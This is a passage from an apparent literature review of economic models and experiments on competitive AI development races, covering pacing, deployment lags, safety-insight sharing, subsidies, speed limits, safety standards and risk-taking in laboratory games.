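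The ability to respond matters most in the middle region. In a one-shot contest, a developer can't get its rival to hold back by holding back itself, because the rival has already chosen. At a hazard of 7%, Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to respond to each other to sustain pacing when *g* = 0.5, but not when *g* = 0.8. At *g* = 0.8, a firm whose rival paced forever and never reacted would get 14.3 from pacing and only 10 from racing.

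Safety progress does not always stop firms from racing. If the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the capabilities of a firm at full speed. This is because racing firms then move above the threshold so slowly that they face little risk for a long time. The model also assumes that safety research continues at the same speed when capabilities stand still. If researchers need more capable systems to make progress on safety, pausing would be less attractive than in the model.

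### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often have more capable systems internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a deployment lag *L*. A new system earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after *L* years. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. With a lag of one year and *g* = 0.5, the lead equals six months of full-speed development, and the firm keeps it even if the rival then starts to race.

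The lag makes no difference if the hazard is so low that pacing isn't worthwhile, or so high that a firm would pace even if its rival never responded. Between those levels, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, the longest lag that allows pacing is about two months at a hazard of 5.1%, one year at 5.5% and nearly five years at 7%. These limits depend on slow growth. If profits, discounting and the hazard all ran ten times as fast, each limit would be a tenth as long.

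Mutual racing is an equilibrium at every lag, even with a high hazard, because a firm that slows down alone can't stop its rival from crossing the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding definition of equilibrium for this part of the paper.

Firms could therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by admitting an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In the earlier models of capability information, publishing results could make close rivals cut corners. Developers in those models chose their level of safety only once, so they couldn't use the information to enforce restraint. When developers can react to each other, each can safely go slowly because it can see a rival speed up and respond.

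*Racing to Ruin* supports the same conclusion for firms that learn a rival has stopped only after a delay of uncertain length. If the delay is too long, both firms may race forever, and disaster is then certain. During the delay, a firm that stops first loses profits to its rival, which also keeps adding to the danger. If the delay is short, both firms do stop, but each prefers to stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped, so they go somewhat past the ceiling.

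### When the size of the disaster drops out

The most pessimistic result concerns a race that ends with a single deployment. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π (pi) the system is safe, and the leader receives a prize *V*, of which a share *S* goes to the other player. Otherwise both players suffer a loss *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

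- for the leader, (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the follower, *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A player wants to deploy first when leading pays more than following. The expected disaster loss, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels. What remains is the condition

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

Suppose that *I* = 10, π = 0.8 and the loser gets nothing. The players race to deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5. If a disaster would cause each of them a loss of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because the players deploy there even though they expect to lose. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000, the range would extend to 262.5 but still start at 12.5, so a bigger shared disaster doesn't delay deployment.

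The size of the disaster cancels out because Tan assumes that if one player waits, its rival will deploy at the same moment, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival might also wait, holding back could prevent the disaster, and its size would matter again. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He argues that their model suits the time before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, each player should expect the other to press ahead.

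Judging by Fudenberg and Koh's models, Tan's result is too bleak for much of a race. In those models, a firm that gets slightly ahead in capability gains very little if its rival can see the lead and follow, whereas in Tan's model the leader wins everything in one move. Tan's result is more plausible for the final step of a race whose winner gains lasting control than for successive product releases.

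Even in Tan's model, players deploy later if they learn that a disaster is more likely, but not if they learn that it would do more harm. If they learn that the chance of a safe outcome is 50%, not 80%, they wait until the prize exceeds 20 instead of 12.5, since a less reliable system is less likely to deliver the prize. Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not deter the race because the winner still takes everything. But by his formula, an accident that made developers doubt their methods would delay them somewhat, although it would also widen the range in which they deploy at an expected loss.

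Learning that a disaster would be more costly can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is the safer one. Suppose a player believes its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. Deploying first then seems to protect the world, an advantage Tan calls the "saviour premium". With a disaster cost of 100, the player deploys once the prize exceeds 6.25, half the earlier figure. With a cost of 200, it would deploy even without a prize. Both players can hold this belief about each other, which gives those most worried about a catastrophe the strongest reason to deploy first.

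### Learning from deployment

Releasing a system may be the only way for developers to find out how dangerous it is. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines how two firms behave when releasing a system also provides information about its danger.

The model has two firms and two periods. Each firm's system is either safe or unsafe, and a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other more likely, since AI companies use similar methods. A firm can deploy in the first period, which reveals whether its system is safe, or test the system privately and decide in the second period whether to deploy. Tests never flag a safe system as unsafe, but they may miss a flaw. A firm that deploys an unsafe system pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system. If only one firm deploys early and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other enters.

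The table gives two examples based on the paper's formulas. In both, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. A firm with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe system and loses 1 from an unsafe one. In the first example, the chance of danger is 55%, tests catch every flaw, and an early firm keeps 80% of the market. In the second, the chance of danger is 60%, tests catch 75% of flaws, and an early firm keeps 60% of the market.

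| Own choice in period 1 | Rival's choice | Expected profit, first example | Expected profit, second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Deploy | Wait | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Wait | Deploy | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Deploy | Deploy | 0.18 | 0.10 |

In the first example, the firms would do best to wait for the tests, from which they would learn everything they need to know. But each can gain market share by deploying early, so both do. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

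In the second example, the tests are less reliable and the reward for being first is smaller. Each firm would rather enter after its rival has found out whether the technology is safe. Both firms therefore wait, although each would expect a higher profit if both deployed. This free-riding hurts the firms, but not necessarily anyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, it is usually best for neither firm to deploy in the first period.

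Worse news about the danger has an effect here similar to that of a higher hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With the other figures from the first example unchanged, both firms deploy early if the chance of danger is below about 57%. Between 57% and 62%, they may both deploy early or both wait, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 62%, both wait.

Choi and colleagues also find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the two technologies become more alike. If one firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so the firm is more likely to face a competitor later and gains more from an early lead. The results apply to accidents that a firm can survive and learn from, not to a catastrophe that ends the race, because no firm would be left to use what it learned.

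### When one developer learns of the danger privately

Test results in Choi and colleagues' model are private, so one firm can discover a danger that its rival misses. In the second example, both firms wait and test. If the technology is unsafe, each test has a 75% chance of revealing it. There is a 38% chance that exactly one firm gets a warning and drops its system, while the other sees a clean result and deploys. There is a 6% chance that both tests miss the flaw. An unsafe technology therefore reaches the market in 44% of cases, and sharing the results would reduce this to 6%.

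In this model, the warned firm has no reason to share its results, because only the firm that deploys bears the damage. If the disaster would ruin both firms, the warned firm would want to alert its rival, but the rival might not believe it. A firm with a clean test result could gain from raising a false alarm, since it would have the market to itself if the rival withdrew. Evidence that the rival can check is therefore more useful than a warning.

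A firm's actions can also reveal its private knowledge to rivals, since a firm that holds back may have seen something alarming. Choi and colleagues describe work by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025) on firms that receive private signals about the same risky project and compete to invest first. In their model, disclosing those signals can reduce wasteful haste or make it worse. The model doesn't include harm to society, so it is of limited use for understanding dangerous technologies.

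Even if both developers learn of the danger, neither may be sure that the other will act on it. *Racing to Ruin* includes a version of its model in which each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops, which could represent a company that has seen the evidence and dismisses it. Here, stopping at once would be best for both firms if they trusted each other. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race forever, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

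When trust is moderate, faster detection doesn't always help. It reduces what each firm loses by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, which can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes even faster, which makes stopping first safe enough.

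## Models of sharing a safety insight and attaching rules to it

If developers tend to use a safety insight to build more powerful systems, a rule that prevents this should preserve more of the insight's safety benefit. In the worked example with an enmity of 1, two developers with safety knowledge θ = 2 choose a performance of 0.667 and run a 33% risk. If a rule holds them at that performance while θ doubles to 4, the risk halves to 17%. Without the rule, they raise performance to 1 and the risk falls only to 25%. It would not fall at all if performance were not capped at 1.

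### A cap on performance

The insight raises each developer's expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.42 with the cap, or to 0.38 without it. But a developer that broke the rule and went up to the ceiling alone would get 0.45 and leave its rival with 0.33, so somebody has to enforce the cap.

The cap also has to apply to every developer. If it binds only one, the other moves to the ceiling and total risk is 22%. Capping one therefore achieves 40% of the reduction that capping both would.

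The cap matters even more for a milder pair of developers, with *e* = 0.5. Raising θ from 2 to 4 leaves total risk at 20% if they are free to respond, but risk falls to 10% if a rule keeps them at their old performance of 0.4.

Under a limit on risk, developers would turn further insights into capability until they reach the ceiling, whereas a cap on performance turns every further insight into safety. Suppose a regulator allows no system with a risk above 17%. With *e* = 1, the developers must drop to a performance of 0.33 at θ = 2, but can go back up to 0.667 once θ reaches 4. The performance cap is therefore the better way to keep lowering the risk, but it gives up whatever good the more capable systems would have done. A regulator would also need a way to measure performance that developers couldn't easily get around.

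### Who should receive the insight

Suppose only one of the two developers has the insight, so θ is 4 for that developer and 2 for its rival. With *e* = 1, the better-informed developer moves to the ceiling. Its rival falls behind and accepts a risk of 37%, up from 33%. Sharing the insight would lower total risk from 30% to 25%, but it would also cut the better-informed developer's expected payoff from 0.43 to 0.38, so that developer would rather keep the insight to itself.

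A cap on performance removes this reason for secrecy. If both developers must keep performance at 0.667, sharing the insight changes neither the first developer's chance of winning nor its own safety. If its enmity were lower, it would gain from sharing, because it would also care whether a rival's victory was safe.

The answer can change if one developer is already ahead. If each unit of the leader's performance counts double in the contest and neither developer is near the ceiling, total risk is 32% at θ = 2.

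- Doubling θ for the leader alone lowers total risk to 29%, because the leader becomes safer and more likely to win.
- Doubling θ for the laggard alone raises total risk to 33%, because it makes the race level.
- Doubling θ for both leaves total risk at 32%.

When losers can also cause a disaster, Emery-Xu and colleagues favour sharing safety knowledge with the leader to keep it from neglecting safety. The worked example only weakly supports this advice, because total risk in this case stays at about 55% whichever developer gets the insight. Helping the leader makes its own system safer, but it also leads the laggard to take more risk, which adds to the total even if the laggard loses.

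### Cheaper computing power

Governments and cloud providers can also help developers by making computing power cheaper. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers buy computing power for both safety and performance, so a lower price leads them to buy more of each. Whether this makes the outcome safer depends on three numbers:

- α is the percentage by which the odds of a safe outcome rise when safety spending rises by 1%.
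- β is the percentage by which performance rises when spending on it rises by 1%.
- *k* is the percentage by which the odds of a safe outcome fall when performance rises by 1%. (Jensen and colleagues call this θ, but it isn't the θ of the worked example.)

For identical developers, cheaper computing power raises safety only if *k* < α/β. To see why, suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that developers double both kinds of spending. If *k* = 0.5, the odds of a safe outcome rise by 19%. If *k* = 2, they fall by 29%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety spending removes. At *k* = 1 the two effects cancel. (The paper's introduction words this condition the other way round, but its abstract and its formal claim agree with the version given here.)

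A safety insight that made powerful systems easier to keep safe would lower *k*, possibly by enough to make cheaper computing power helpful instead of harmful.

A small subsidy for a single developer may raise the risk, but a large enough one brings it close to zero, because rivals can hardly compete and the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues caution that this holds only if developers value performance just as a way to win. A developer that wanted powerful AI for its own sake might keep pursuing performance even without serious rivals.

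If safety gets much harder as performance rises, a moderate subsidy is usually better given to the developer that gets more performance out of its computing power, because a wider lead takes some pressure off that developer. If safety and performance hardly conflict, and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the less productive developer is better, because a wider gap would push that developer to cut corners on safety. When the conflict is very strong, giving no subsidy can be best.

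Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the more cautious developer is reliably safer only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the less cautious developer greatly underestimates how hard safety is. If the developers differ instead in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidizing the less cautious one is often safer, because this eases the pressure on it to compete and its cautious rival doesn't cut corners much in response. These results come from computer calculations at many combinations of parameter values, not from proofs.

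### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader that would lose by giving knowledge away might still trade it. In their preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the leader shares discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

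In each period of the model, two states decide whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits, which are larger for a state that has the discovery to itself. Any discovery may also produce transformative AI, which ends the race in favour of the state that made the discovery.

Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between the states stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing permanently.

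Both states would lose something if this deal ended, so no court or world government has to enforce it. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first and avoids the accidents that a second research programme would cause. The laggard gets a steady supply of technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for research.

The pact holds only if these benefits exceed what each state could gain by breaking it, which depends on how far apart the states are. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact holds only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather race. At three or more, the leader is so far ahead that it would rather stop sharing.

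This narrow window appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would keep racing however far behind it was. If they are worth less, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, because the laggard either accepts the pact or gives up on its own. If they are worth too much, no pact holds at any gap.

High stakes can make agreement easier. In Stafford and Trager's example, losing the race harms a state four times as much as winning benefits it. When the harm is reduced to equal the benefit, the pact fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything.

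The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but the laggard could take a lump sum and keep racing. If the leader makes regular payments, it may stop once it is so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat. A laggard that expects this starts racing before the payments stop, so the deal can fail from the beginning. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race. For some parameter values in the model, though, only payments work.

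The pact can hold even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, as long as transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely or severe. It can also hold if the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries. In that case, the leader shares something on a fixed schedule, but it may have nothing new to share when a transfer is due, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader was unlucky or is cheating.

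Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. After countries without them objected, the final treaty also promised those countries access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them.

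It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the trade. Military alliances also played a part, and some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

The model doesn't include spending on safety, so applying it to safety insights is an inference. Safety insights seem well suited to such a trade because they make the laggard's use of the technology less dangerous, and the pact prevents the laggard from using them to race. But the laggard also has to accept that its rival will get transformative AI first. A small country under an ally's protection might accept that more readily than a great power would.

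### A common limit on speed

Gan estimates how much a rule on the speed of development could achieve if it bound every laboratory. In the baseline, three racing laboratories spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The rule sets the same research share for all three, at the level that maximizes their joint payoff. This lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6%.

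The laboratories race for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger its research creates, because the other two bear the rest. Each also has a better chance of winning a commercial prize if it arrives early. Gan removes these reasons one at a time.

| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
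| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule when done first, but only the remaining 39% if the laboratories already count all the danger from their own research. The average is 65%. The order matters because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm reacts three times as strongly to any reward for speed as one that counts all of it.

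The contest accounts for less of the gap if the technology is less dangerous. If the probability of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead of 75%, its share is 69% when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second, or 44% on average. These shares also depend on the calibration. Gan fitted the strength of the contest to a 50% research share, so the contest has to account for whatever the other forces can't.

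The common rule is so strict that it nearly stops capability research, and systems still improve only because available computing power keeps growing. A rule that allowed no more than a year's delay would leave a 47% risk.

Unlike a fixed cap, this rule also loosens as safety research improves. If safety research became twice as productive, the best common research share would rise from 0.06% to about 2%, and the risk would fall from 5.8% to 3.5%. Even cooperating laboratories would therefore use part of the benefit of a safety insight to go faster.

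#### Restraint by one laboratory

If only one laboratory adopted the common rule's research share, its two rivals would slow down only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. A milder limit of 10% on one laboratory's research share would achieve 30% of the reduction from the same limit on all three.

#### Publishing every capability finding

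In Gan's model, if every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule even without a limit on speed. No laboratory could get ahead, because its rivals would learn of every discovery at once. Each would also have to take into account the full danger of its research, because a discovery would advance every laboratory's systems.

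This is an ideal case. Gan points out that real publication comes with delays, that laboratories keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out people who might deliberately use the findings to cause harm, and it concerns findings about capabilities rather than safety. Publishing a safety insight doesn't remove the reward for getting ahead, so developers can still respond by speeding up.

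#### The White House Accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The Accord calls for internal safety controls and outside audits, but it sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Gan therefore predicts that it won't slow the race, because each laboratory would gain as much from speeding up as it did before.

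The audits could still reduce the risk by leading laboratories to do more safety work. If every laboratory raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would offset part of the benefit by raising capability research to 75% of computing power, the most then available. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

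This prediction assumes, perhaps too pessimistically, that laboratories can't slow down on the condition that others do the same, because each laboratory in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a slower pace if they see each other's progress soon enough, and outside auditors might help them do so. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may not get the information they need.

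#### Where the calibration fails

Gan's inputs are illustrative, and for some of them no strength of contest makes the laboratories choose the 50% research share on which the baseline rests. This happens if:

- the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months;
- the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%;
- a year's pause at the start of takeoff would still leave a risk above about 49%, compared with 40% in the baseline; or
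- more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful systems in use, and the rest from training stronger ones.

The laboratories don't necessarily stop racing in these cases. If Gan keeps the contest at its baseline strength and shortens the takeoff period to 9 or 12 months, they race as fast as they can. If the probability of catastrophe is low enough, they would exceed the 50% share even without a contest, because they see too little danger to wait.

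The 12% limit matters because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the probability during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but someone who accepts the survey figures has little reason to rely on Gan's claim that the contest is the main cause of the race.

### Minimum safety standards

Many proposed rules set a minimum level of safety instead of limiting performance or speed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a rule can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company.

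In one model, a general-purpose developer builds an AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can add to the system's safety, at a cost that grows with the square of its contribution. In the simplest version, the two companies share revenue that rises in proportion to the system's final level of safety.

The table gives an example based on the paper's formulas, with an equal split of revenue. The standard applies only to the specialist's finished product. The safety levels are amounts on an arbitrary scale, not probabilities.

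| Minimum standard | Developer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A standard of 0.38 reduces safety by about a quarter, even though the companies would have exceeded that standard without regulation. Before the standard, the developer had to contribute because the specialist would add only 0.25 on its own. The standard forces the specialist to make up any shortfall, so the developer can stop investing and still collect half the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak standard has this effect.

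A safety standard for both companies can avoid the problem. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must deliver a product with a level of 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Without a standard, both companies do too little safety work, because each company's work also earns money for the other. The standard lets each rely on the other to do more, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

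This problem differs from risk compensation because the developer does less safety work itself, rather than using the other company's safety work to build a more powerful system. But a regulator that required specialists to adopt a new safety technique could run into the same difficulty if developers responded by making their own models less safe.

### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* gives a more optimistic account of how companies behave without regulation. Its example is a group of competing travel agencies whose customer-service chatbots all run on one provider's language model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers reputational damage or a fine.

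Safety investment lowers a firm's costs by making these accidents rarer. This helps the firm win business from its rivals, so competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider doesn't pay for accidents itself, but it also has a reason to invest because firms will pay higher fees for a safer model.

The provider may still invest too little, because its work benefits every firm that uses the model but it receives only part of that benefit when it negotiates fees. The firms might all be better off if they paid the provider to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce such a deal. A subsidy for the provider's safety work could help. More competition among the firms isn't always good for safety, because it lowers their profits and can leave them with less reason to invest.

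Weak standards don't backfire in this market, as they can in Laufer and colleagues' model. The paper attributes the difference to that model's simpler costs and lack of explicit competition among firms. How firms respond to the provider seems especially important. Here, each firm has a target level of safety and makes up whatever the provider leaves undone, so a standard below that target changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the unregulated specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer does, and fills the gap only when a standard requires it to. Which model fits better probably varies by industry.

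A strict standard raises safety in this market, but it also reduces profits. Firms may then decide not to use AI, or the provider may leave the market.

The paper explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that companies can reduce by training on more data. It assumes that this extra training doesn't make the model less useful, so companies never have to choose between safety and performance. Its results therefore apply better to ordinary product failures, where regulators may have less to do, than to the shared disasters in the contest models.

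## Experiments and accident data on people who compete under risk

Depending on their assumptions, the models predict that competitors will keep most of a safety insight's benefit, cancel it, or end up in more danger than before. Laboratory games and accident records give some evidence of how people actually respond. In the games, researchers set the level of danger and watch what players do. The accident records show how drivers behaved after their cars became safer.

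### A race between pairs of players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs, each playing a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward. An Unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and also earned more money in that round.

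The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental currency, worth £2. Players who tied shared the prize.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. At a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds ran a 30% risk.

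The table shows expected earnings, calculated from the paper's formulas, for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Own play | Rival's play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the best reply is to match the rival, so it is an equilibrium for both to play Safe or for both to play Unsafe. In the evolutionary race model, the strategy that earns more against an even mixture of Safe and Unsafe rivals spreads. That strategy is Unsafe when the maximum risk is below about 66% and Safe when it is above, so the model predicts mostly Unsafe play at 60% and mostly Safe play at 90%.

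Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a similar prediction, that players would choose Safe more often when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But in the main analysis, which covers 338 players from the second round onward, players chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds at both levels of risk.

#### What this suggests about safety insights

Moving from the 90% game to the 60% game is like a safety insight that cuts the danger of reckless development by a third. Unsafe play did not measurably increase, so players kept the whole benefit. A winner who chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds ran a risk of about 51% in the 90% game and 34% in the 60% game. To cancel the improvement, players would have had to choose Unsafe in about 85% of rounds in the 60% game.

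The experiment isn't precise enough to rule out risk compensation. A rough calculation from the reported effect size suggests that the true difference in Unsafe play could be as much as six or seven percentage points in either direction. But even an increase of that size would offset only about a quarter of the benefit, far from the sudden switch that the threshold model predicts.

Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10% game than in the 60% game, in 64% of rounds. (One caption in the paper reverses this contrast, but the table of averages shows it correctly.) The increase would offset only about 3% of the fall in risk. This comparison is also weaker than the one between the 60% and 90% games. The researchers added the 10% game later, after seeing that players weren't behaving as their original model predicted. South Africans made up 69% of its players but only 23% of those in the 60%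 game, and the effect of the risk level isn't statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics.

The response may have been weak partly because players could take risks in small amounts. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race. In a nine-round race, that choice creates a setback risk of 10% in the most dangerous game and 7% in the 60% game, so it is a good gamble in both. The threshold model omits this option because its players must be safe or unsafe for the whole race.

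Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model with players who copy their rival's last move. If players respond strongly to differences in earnings, this model still predicts a large change between 60% and 90%. But it fits the data better when players respond weakly to those differences and experiment often, which is a reason to doubt sharp thresholds in general.

The design also leaves out one part of risk compensation, the reaction to a change in danger, because each player saw only one level. Developers who receive a safety insight know how dangerous their technology was before, and people who notice an improvement might respond more strongly than people who have only known the lower danger.

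#### Rivals and race position

Before the race, the researchers also measured each player's attitude to risk by having them choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. These choices did not predict how often players played Unsafe. This fits the view that people's situation matters more than their character, although a single choice between gambles is a crude measure of character.

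A rival's behaviour was a better predictor. In the fullest version of the main analysis, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round is 0.607, so a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have had a 65% chance.

This result is exploratory, since the researchers looked for it after their planned comparisons had failed. It also depends on the statistical model. In the preregistered model, which allows each pair its own general tendency toward Unsafe play, the coefficient is only 0.282 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from some pairs being more reckless throughout.

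The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely significant, and not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a competitor who is behind may gamble to catch up.

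The experiment also can't show how much of the recklessness was due to competition, because every player had a rival. A version without rivals would be a useful comparison.

The most important limitation is that each player's risk was private. In the 90% game, someone who chose Safe once and then copied a rival who always chose Unsafe would finish half a step behind but earn about 17 units, while the winner could expect only 12. Losing a race to a reckless AI developer would not protect the loser from a shared disaster. The players were also members of the public competing for a few pounds, rather than executives who answer to investors, colleagues and regulators.

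### Groups that face a shared catastrophe

Experiments on climate cooperation model shared risk more closely. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied 400 students in groups of ten. They did not mention the climate to the students, so the results could apply to other shared dangers.

Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a catastrophe cost every member €15. Each student's equal share of the target was 15 chips, which cost €6.

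Before buying anything, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution of their own, neither of which was binding. They then chose their actual contributions at the same time, without seeing what the others would do.

Barrett and Dannenberg varied what the students knew about the catastrophe. In some groups, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In others, preventing the catastrophe could take anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. A third set of groups faced both uncertainties. A computerized spinning wheel determined the unknown amounts after everyone had contributed.

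Groups did no worse when they were uncertain about the size of the loss. All ten groups that knew only the threshold avoided the catastrophe, as did eight of the ten that knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one student contributed much less than promised.

Cooperation failed when groups didn't know the threshold. Of the 20 such groups, 16 faced certain catastrophe and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it. On average, these 20 groups proposed higher targets than groups that knew the threshold, about 166 chips, but bought only about 78.

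#### Why the threshold matters so much

A student's incentive to buy one more chip depends on how much loss it can prevent. Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 and everyone else has bought an equal share. The last expensive chip costs a student €1 and prevents a €15 loss, so buying it is worthwhile.

If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range reduces the probability of catastrophe by only one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the student who buys it, plus the €0.05 that every chip earns, so the student gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. The ten students together gain €2, so they would do best if everyone bought more, but each student does better by leaving it to the others.

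In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), the same researchers tested how precise the information has to be. They kept the average threshold at 150 and compared five ranges, with ten groups for each. According to their model, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the range is no wider than 15.8 chips. The values in the second column follow from the rules of the game.

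| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to the buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Up to €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while no group in the 140–160 condition had any chance. As the model predicts, cooperation collapsed where a chip was worth less to its buyer than the €1 it cost.

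The top and bottom rows match the 2012 experiment's results so closely that the two papers probably share those groups, so these rows shouldn't count as separate confirmation. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports a different experiment with much the same pattern. Every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and uncertainty generally made success less likely. Groups did especially badly when they also didn't know the odds of the different thresholds. They did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly.

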